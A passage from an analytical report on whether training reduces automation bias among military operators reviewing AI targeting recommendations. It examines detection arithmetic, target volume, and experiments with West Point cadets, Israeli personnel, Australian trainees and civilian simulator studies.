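If a course teaches only that the software makes mistakes, the operator becomes more suspicious, but *d′* stays at 0.59. An operator who catches 60 percent of the wrong recommendations (*z* = 0.25) will then also reject about 37 percent of the right ones (*z* = 0.25 − 0.59 = −0.34). A better course would teach what the mistakes look like. If it raised *d′* to 1.09, the operator could catch the same 60 percent and reject only 20 percent of the right ones.

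| Operator | Wrong ones approved | Right ones rejected | Wrong attacks among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60 of 780, or 1 in 13 |
| More suspicious | 40 of 100 | about 332 of 900 | 40 of 608, or 1 in 15 |
| Better at telling them apart | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 40 of 760, or 1 in 19 |

Suspicion alone helps here because this operator has at least a slight ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. It prevents 20 wrong attacks, but the operator also rejects about 152 correct recommendations. That may be acceptable when planners have a week to go through a list of buildings. If the recommendations are warnings of incoming missiles, each correct one that the operator rejects could lead to deaths.

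Overall accuracy is a poor way to grade these operators because it rewards them for approving whatever the software recommends. The operator makes 240 mistakes of both kinds combined before training and 220 after the better course. Someone who approved everything would make only 100.

Telling people how a machine tends to err may change only their threshold for reporting a target. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which some participants were told about the bias of an automated target recognition aid. This information changed how the aid affected their threshold, but they were no better at telling targets from non-targets than participants who had not received it.

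The detection model suits questions with a factual answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, but it is harder to apply to proportionality. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone studying how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. An instructor would likewise have to decide which attacks would cause excessive civilian harm before counting how many the students caught.

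### Errors that leave no sign on the screen

The calculation so far assumes that wrong recommendations look at least slightly different from right ones. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people who monitor an AI system must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Training can help them notice and interpret information, but it cannot supply information that the system does not show.

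When software labels a school bus as an armoured vehicle, an operator with a second camera view can see the error. But if a database lists a building as a barracks, although the soldiers left two years ago and a clinic has since moved in, the operator has no sign that anything is wrong. The software matches the building to its entry correctly, the coordinates agree, and the aerial image shows an ordinary roof. Checking a second database would not help if it had copied the entry from the first.

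The software's own confidence may not help an operator catch errors either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable medical model may make a confident but wrong prediction on an unfamiliar case.

Some errors enter before the software assesses any particular building or person. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of targeting software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. An operator who compares a face or an address with a file is mostly checking the last of these. If someone configured the system with too broad a definition of a fighter, the operator could correctly confirm the name and address of a person it is unlawful to attack.

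Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the example leave no sign on the screen. The operator rejects these at the same rate as right recommendations, so 24 of the 30 pass. Even if training taught the operator to catch all of the other 70, the operator would catch at most 76 of the 100 unless they also rejected more right recommendations.

Better design can make some of these errors visible. If the screen showed that the entry for the barracks was two years old, a trained operator would have a reason to request a new check, while an untrained one might ignore the date. However, Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that displays meant to explain an AI system add complexities of their own, which can compromise human control.

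### More recommendations and less time

The number of wrong approvals equals the number of recommendations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that the operator misses. Before training, the operator approved 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 wrong recommendations. Suppose the better course raises the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent, but the military also triples the number of recommendations. The operator would then approve 3,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 120 wrong recommendations, twice as many as before training. A 50 percent increase in volume would have been enough to cancel the benefit of the course.

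The error rate would still fall from one wrong attack in 13 to one in 19, so a spokesperson could truthfully say that training had cut it by almost a third, even though the number of wrong attacks had doubled. To keep the number at 60, operators would have to catch 80 percent of the wrong recommendations. If 30 percent of the errors leave no sign on the screen, 72 would get through even if operators caught all the others.

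A single reviewer working an eight-hour shift without a break has 29 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations, but less than 10 seconds for each of 3,000. Journalists have reported reviews of comparable length in Gaza. Two more reviewers would restore the 29 seconds, though 120 wrong recommendations would still pass. Without the extra reviewers, the improvement from training might not last. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. If haste pushed the catch rate back down to 40 percent, 180 wrong recommendations would pass.

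This arithmetic assumes that the military attacks every approved target. If it carried out only 780 attacks, as it did before training, about 41 would be wrong, fewer than the original 60. More recommendations add wrong attacks only to the extent that they lead to more attacks.

### Lawful attacks in larger numbers

Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem fear that it will. They argue that this could cause far more destruction even if every attack were lawful. The law of war permits some attacks, but it does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They have often attacked far fewer targets than the law allowed, for moral, practical or operational reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all.

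Decision-support systems weaken the last of these limits. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If commanders expected each attack to kill one civilian and reasonably judged that proportionate every time, attacking all the targets would mean about 18,000 expected civilian deaths a year instead of 100, without a single violation. Shereshevsky considers the danger greatest where hostility between the two sides has already weakened moral and practical restraint.

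Better-trained operators would not solve this problem, and might approve lawful targets faster. The argument also casts doubt on part of the detection model, which counts every rejection of a correct recommendation as a loss. An operator may sometimes see that an attack is lawful but reject it because they decide it is not worth killing the family next door. A course that marked this decision as a mistake would discourage restraint.

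*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses a related idea to argue against autonomous weapons, even those that follow the rules better than people do. According to a University of Haifa summary, the argument centers on the power to withhold lethal force for reasons of dignity and discretion.

Some evidence supports the premise about speed. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that generated 200 target options in seconds, work that it says would previously have taken many analysts several weeks. More target options do not necessarily lead to more attacks, because an air force may run short of bombs, aircraft or people to review targets before it runs short of targets.

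The law may also impose more restraint than the argument suggests. The duty to take feasible steps to verify a target applies to the fiftieth target of the day as much as to the first, so a military that increased its attacks without enough staff to check them could break the law. Proportionality should also become harder to satisfy as a military moves on to less important targets, because killing a junior fighter usually brings less advantage than destroying a command post. How much these rules would limit attacks depends on what commanders consider feasible and how generously they estimate the military advantage.

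Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. It remains an open question whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would carry out as many attacks as human planners could prepare. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without such software, but they bombed large areas. A military that has to identify a specific military objective for each attack depends much more on its supply of targets. The danger is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. Because of this danger, a fall in violations would not prove that fewer civilians were dying.

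As one remedy, Shany and Shereshevsky explore a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the rule could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

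### Teaching commanders when not to use a system

Supporters of training can reply that it can also teach commanders when to restrict a system or switch it off. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns and changes how an organisation uses the system. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides one wrong result, while a clinical lead suspends the software for the kinds of case where it has been failing.

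A commander could do something similar by suspending recommendations for a district where the population has moved and the database is out of date, which would avoid errors that no operator could see. The commander could also limit recommendations to the number reviewers can properly check. Commanders can often make these decisions before a shift begins, without an operator's time pressure. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, recommends simulations that teach commanders to evaluate a system's behaviour and recognise anomalies, along with procedures that encourage critical use. Kahn adds that armed forces have unusual control over how people use their technology, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training.

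This is a good reply because it addresses several problems that operator training does not. But commanders can recognise a pattern of errors only if someone finds out what the attacks hit and tells them. They also need a usable alternative, since switching off the software may mean returning to a manual process that produces more errors. And they need to know what their superiors expect. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations, even though some may have less than 90 seconds to decide.

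In the worked example, a commander who kept the number of recommendations at 1,000 would have 40 wrong approvals after the better course instead of 120, but also 1,440 fewer correct approvals. A course can teach commanders about this trade-off, but one whose superiors count targets struck will have a strong reason not to hold the number down.

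## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Most of the studies behind the theory involved pilots, plant workers or doctors. In three recent experiments, researchers asked soldiers and officer trainees to identify or attack simulated targets with help from AI. The participants deferred to the machine less than many critics of military AI had feared. If training was the reason, these results would be good evidence that training improves how people rely on a machine, which is the fourth of the six steps between a course and fewer violations.

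### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 young members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had three features to go by: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

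Participants first practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Then they classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. After most answers they received a second opinion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some trials participants received no advice and had no chance to change their answer.

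The cadets took part in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the researchers could reach students of every subject. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. The comparison group came from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. Its 9,000 participants were adults from Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, and city dwellers from China and Russia. The researchers compared the West Point cadets only with participants aged 25 or under who had attended university.

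To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice. They used only the five easier pictures, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The estimates adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and sex, were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, roughly double the raw figures because they used a different denominator.

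| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which participants switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower pair of percentages includes trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted estimates leave those trials out. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of the trials should have contained wrong advice. Doubling the lower percentages to account for this gives almost exactly the adjusted figures, so adjusting for age, sex and the other variables changed very little.

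The higher pair is more useful for judging an operator, because it estimates how often people follow wrong advice. Cadets did so about one time in 12, although with only 20 such cases the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 percent. Neither pair counts cadets who misidentified the aircraft from the start and then received equally wrong advice, because they had no correct answer to abandon, even though their final answer was also wrong.

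Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, but these numbers are too high to be real rejections. The cadets' 44.4 percent is 229 of the same 516 trials, and only about 258 of those contained correct advice. Even people who guessed every answer would have agreed with correct advice half the time, leaving about 129 trials in which they disagreed with it. The figures therefore don't show that the cadets resisted wrong advice better without refusing more of the right advice, as calibrated reliance requires.

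The 229 therefore seem to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it after the advice confirmed it. If so, the near-equality of the two groups is weak evidence of how often each refused good advice. Including these cadets also undermines the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

### Whether West Point's teaching explains the difference

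All West Point cadets, including those studying English, learn about military technology and its responsible use. The academy describes its AI teaching as a path from basic concepts to applied expertise, with skills in human-machine teaming for everyone. The cadets took the test at the end of the 2024–25 academic year, which had the theme "The Human and the Machine". They also go through basic training and take courses such as Introduction to Warfighting. Kahn and colleagues suggest that all this made the cadets better at using AI, but say that they cannot prove it and that the causes are beyond the scope of the paper.

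The cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.53 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, while the comparison group scored 0.27. However, once the researchers accounted for group membership, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI teaching protected the cadets. The measure may be too crude to detect the benefit, since it covers things like whether people can program and whether they have used a translation website. Alternatively, the protection may have come from military training in general or from something other than training.

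One possible explanation is skill at the task. In the practice round, cadets classified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. A cadet who has clearly seen the shape of a tail has a reason to ignore advice that contradicts it, while someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice, especially from a source that the researchers have described as extensively tested. Participants could not have known that the advice was right only about half the time, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

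Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and found that they did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation. But a score based on five pictures measures skill only roughly, so adjusting for it removes only part of any difference in skill.

The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that it is still fair because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they acknowledge that the cadets' higher scores partly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. By 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, so a civilian class tested that year might also have been more sceptical.

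The groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students. Of the cadets in the study, 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public group, and more of the cadets were studying science or engineering. The public group came from nine countries, and the adjusted estimates do not account for nationality. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

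Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the young public group made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues connect this with the academy's aim of teaching "justified confidence", in which trust matches a system's actual accuracy. But the supposedly well-tested source was right no more often than the other, so the result shows that cadets responded to the description, not that they could tell good advice from bad. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it could also lead an operator to follow a well-tested system when it makes a mistake that the tests did not cover.

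In their nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are especially likely to overestimate their understanding. A brief introduction, such as the course the Marine Corps has ordered for every Marine, could conceivably take some people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing just enough to over-trust it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not teach anyone, so this remains a possibility for course designers to check.

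The experiment's procedure may also have kept automation bias low in both groups. Participants answered first, saw the advice, and then saw their original answer again before deciding. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective safeguards encourage people to check a machine's output independently, and this procedure makes everyone do so. An analyst who opens a target file with the software's recommendation already at the top may never form a separate opinion.

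Participants had no chance to reconsider when they received no advice, so the researchers also could not test for errors of omission, such as overlooking civilians because the software has not marked any.

In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' education is probably not representative of the military today. The headline goes further than the researchers did. A sergeant who reviews targets may never have had a similar education. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. They also point out that a military could cause over-reliance through its own procedures, by instructing people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Individual resistance to automation bias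 would then help little.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The experiment on approving strikes that Shereshevsky describes was a joint project with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers planned to show military personnel intelligence on possible targets, attributed to either AI or human analysts. They wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they doubted the technology and were unsure who would answer for its mistakes.

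According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, the team rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. That is a large sample for research of this kind, and the participants come from a military that already uses such tools.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. According to Shereshevsky, the difference was especially clear when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge a common assumption among legal scholars that people who review AI recommendations do little more than rubber-stamp them.

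The West Point cadets, by contrast, changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advisers. The difference in stakes may explain this. Whether a picture shows a friendly aircraft is a question of fact, but approving a strike that may kill a family is also a moral decision, and people may be less willing to let software influence it.

The Israeli result is good evidence about how willing people are to act on advice from AI, but much weaker evidence about compliance with the law, because an approval rate does not distinguish lawful strikes from unlawful ones. The table uses invented figures for a case in which participants consider 100 proposed strikes, of which 70 would be lawful and 30 unlawful.

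| Source of advice | Lawful strikes approved | Unlawful strikes approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 60 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 80 |
| AI, if participants check more carefully | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70 |
| AI, if participants are only more reluctant | 50 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 70 |

In both AI cases the approval rate falls from 80 to 70 percent. In the first, participants approve half as many unlawful strikes. In the second, they approve the same number, so unlawful strikes make up a larger share of those approved. To find out which happened, researchers would need scenarios that independent lawyers had assessed beforehand, and separate counts of the lawful and unlawful strikes that participants approved.

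The comparison with human advice also limits what the researchers can conclude about automation bias. If participants had approved 80 percent of wrong recommendations from human officers and 70 percent of wrong ones from the software, the researchers would have recorded an aversion to algorithms, even though participants accepted seven out of ten of the software's mistakes. People in a hierarchy may defer to intelligence whatever its source, and comparing two sources cannot detect a tendency to defer to both.

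A preference for human advice is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software deserved more trust than it received. An officer who knows that analysts can explain where their information came from, but doesn't know whether a program can, may be right to treat the two differently.

That may be why the extra information closed the gap. According to the abstract, features explaining the AI's output encouraged people to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. If so, designers could improve people's reliance on a system without training them. But more detail can also make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate, so a rise in approvals is an improvement only if people approve more of the right targets. An out-of-date entry for a barracks, for example, would look better supported with a unit name and a date of construction.

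A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is accurate, some of the variation in approvals came from attitudes that lessons about software would not change. Another commenter contrasted the findings with press reports that operators of the Lavender system approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching.

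Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations and recommends research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less. Fatigue would be an obvious one, because a reservist who hesitates over a few strikes in a survey might stop hesitating by the fortieth strike of a night shift.

### Australian trainees deciding whether to shoot

The Australian experiment came closest to measuring compliance with the law, because its designers decided in advance which shots were permissible. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes the experiment, which tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer account by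 the same team, gives the detailed results.

Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, with colleagues on the ground to protect. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked if they decided to shoot. In one series of clips, a person in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin and produced either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software adds to a video feed, and some of these labels were wrong.

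According to the briefing, civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, not merely on seeing a weapon. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the law of war and these rules of engagement required it. In practice, that meant shooting the people who produced a rifle or gun and sparing those who produced a camera or phone.

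In the first round, held in August 2024 with 54 trainees, the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round in September with 27 new trainees. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
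| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The longer paper attributes these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but they average exactly to its overall rates for both series, 77.6 and 69.4 percent.)

In the blurred clips, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, which suggests that chance produced much of the variation. The 27 trainees in the second round made 324 decisions, or roughly 108 for each kind of label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points.

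The object in the person's hand made far more difference than the label. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated the chance that trainees would decide correctly about a wrongly labelled person in military clothing. In the clear clips from the cabin series, it was 94 percent if the person had a rifle and 32 percent if the person had a camera. With blurred video, the figures were 87 and 20 percent. The researchers had chosen a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects, and most trainees evidently took it for a weapon.

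This conflicts with another conclusion in the same paper, that the trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. As evidence, the researchers write that in the clear clips trainees were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have fired. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. They fit if they instead mean that 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, about three in ten shots in the clear clips and nearly four in ten in the blurred clips were at someone holding a camera or phone. The trainees' main fault would have been firing too readily.

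Most of these shots were probably errors, not deliberate breaches of the rules. After each clip, the trainees said whether they felt they had made the right decision, and the great majority were confident even when they were wrong. The scoring does not distinguish between a trainee who was mistakenly certain of having seen a rifle and one who was unsure but fired anyway, ignoring the requirement for positive identification. It also combines the law with rules of engagement, which can be stricter. Under the law of war, combatants may generally attack an enemy soldier who is holding only a camera, but shooting a person in uniform with a camera counted as an incorrect decision.

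Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes if the trainees had believed them. The statistical model estimates the average effect of labels across decisions about both armed and unarmed people, so it does not show whether correct labels helped with the camera, where the trainees most needed help.

The trainees had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and about half were. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after noticing its first mistake. Some also found the clips slow, and with 20 seconds to watch one person, the trainees had time to decide for themselves. Ignoring a tool that is wrong half the time is good calibrated reliance, but it does not show how the same trainees would use a tool that is right 95% of the time.

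The West Point experiment has a similar weakness, since its advice was also right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues mention a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Both experiments may therefore underestimate how often trainees would follow the rare mistakes of a good system. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future trials use 80 percent accuracy, more moving people, less time and less obvious threats.

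Of the Australian team's 81 trainees, 40 had completed an introductory university course in military ethics, but neither paper reports whether they made better decisions than the other 41.

Comparing the two rounds cannot show whether the course improved trainees' decisions. In the first round, 57 percent of trainees had taken the course, compared with 33 percent in the second, and the first group made more correct decisions. But the first group also saw clearer video, and nearly all of them were in their third year, while almost half of the second group were in their second year. Even a comparison within one round would be hard to interpret, because trainees who had taken the course might have differed from the others in their degree subjects or interests.

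The warning about faulty labels was a very short form of training on the system. Dobos and colleagues suggest that it may have made the trainees sceptical enough to disregard the labels. Since every trainee heard the warning, the experiment cannot show whether it had that effect. The longer paper recommends adding AI-assisted decisions to the military curriculum so that operators learn the limits of such tools, which may be sensible, but the experiment did not test this recommendation.

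### What officers say about trust

Surveys of trust are easier to run than experiments on decisions and can reach more senior people. In a conjoint experiment, Lushenko, of the US Army War College, asked American military personnel to judge imaginary AI systems, with varying features, used in strategic deliberations during a crisis. The respondents' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, and international regulation increased it. According to Kahn and colleagues, an earlier survey by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that cadets trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on its use and oversight.

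These answers are evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine tells them, but they are a poor substitute for watching what people do. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public group, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. A person's trust score in that study did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. In the blurred Australian clips, trainees said that wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 45 percent of cases, but they made at least as many correct decisions with wrong labels as with right ones.

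### Training that nobody assigned

None of the three teams assigned training at random. The West Point researchers controlled whether the advice was right, the Israeli team varied where the intelligence came from, and the Australian team chose the labels. They could examine the effects of these factors, but participants arrived with whatever training they already had. The Israeli and Australian studies describe how people with military experience responded to particular tools, but had no untrained group for comparison. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians, but it cannot separate the effect of the academy's teaching from those of its admissions process, the cadets' skill with aircraft or the three years between the surveys.

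West Point could run a fairer test by randomly choosing half of a year group to take its AI lessons before the aircraft exercise and having the other half take them afterwards. Both halves would have passed the same admissions process and seen the same three years of news about chatbots, so a difference in how often they followed wrong advice would be much easier to attribute to the lessons.

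## Experiments that change the training

Psychologists outside the armed forces have already run simple versions of the test that West Point could run. They assigned people to different kinds of training, gave them all the same imperfect machine and counted their mistakes. Most participants were students, and the machines ran simulated aircraft or life-support systems.

### Warnings and instructions

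*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes two experiments with students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge had gone into the red or the aircraft had passed a marker on the map, and recommended a response. The experimenters warned the students that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

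In the first experiment, 80 students dealt with 100 events each, and half of the students had the aid. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The warning may have affected the students' opinions more than their behaviour. On average they estimated that 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed most of its mistakes. Even so, taking the aid away would have lowered performance overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84.

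The second experiment varied the training. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Each crew received one of three kinds of instruction, and the aid then gave it six wrong directives.

| What the experimenters told the crew | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check it | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check it, because people over-rely on such aids and make two typical kinds of error | 2.59 | 43% |

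Crews given the explanation of typical errors followed a third fewer wrong directives than crews given the weakest instruction. The difference is about 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a few minutes of teaching. Skitka also reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the plain order to check, but this is less certain, because with about 32 crews in each group, the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more.

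The improvement from 64 to 43 percent is close to the one in the worked example about reviewing targets, where 50 percent more recommendations cancelled the benefit. Skitka reports only how the crews responded to missing and wrong directives, so it is unclear whether the explanation also made them ignore correct ones.

None of the instructions reduced errors of omission. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, with no significant difference between the groups. One likely reason is that a rule to check every directive applies only when a directive appears.

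Pairs also did no better than people working alone, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat in their journal article. If two people each followed 54 percent of wrong directives, the average across the experiment, and checked independently, they would both follow the same wrong directive only 29 percent of the time. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve and could not press the buttons, so a pair with a better division of work might do better. But a military that requires two people to approve each target can't assume that the second person will check independently.

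Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. The level of accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not appeared. An instructor who relies on an operator's own account of a mistake may therefore draw the wrong lesson from it.

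### Practice with a faulty machine

An instructor can let a machine fail during practice instead of telling trainees that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested both methods on 24 engineering students, but later excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

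The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it might fail. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly on the ten practice faults. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure the students noticed. In the test, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

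| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three in four | about three in four |

The difference at the first missed fault is the largest effect of training in any of these experiments, but it is based on very few people, since the percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second missed fault the difference had almost disappeared, because the students who had received only the warning had now experienced a failure themselves. In a simulator, it hardly matters whether someone first experiences a failure in practice or during the test, but an air-defence crew's first failure on duty could kill people.

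The practice did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, and they watched the system more closely when the aid was silent. But when the aid raised an alarm, both groups checked only about 60 percent of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnosis.

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses in an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In their summary, Bahner and colleagues do not report that fewer trainees followed wrong advice. People can check thoroughly and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it.

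Most of the others had not checked enough readings. On earlier faults, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. More checking would probably help, but a course also has to teach people to recognize a contradiction and act on it.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an automated aid. A targeting program might label the wrong vehicle, miss a civilian, or give an old location for the right person. Practice with the first kind of failure may not prepare operators for the other two. Such training also requires instructors who know how the software fails, so Bainbridge's objection about unknown faults still applies.

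Practice with a machine that never fails may do harm. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that were correct for the first ten images, to establish the system's credibility. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions later cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81 to 25 percent. The experiment had no group that started with a faulty system, so it can't show how much of this fall came from the flawless start. Still, an hour-long demonstration in which new software performs perfectly is a poor introduction for people who will have to catch its mistakes.

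### General courses on AI

Courses that explain what AI can and cannot do are easier to deliver to a large force. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that shows how much automation bias can remain after such a course. All 44 physicians recruited had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped.

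Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the chatbot's own recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Assessors marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which advice each physician had seen.

The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. This difference is averaged over six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on them.

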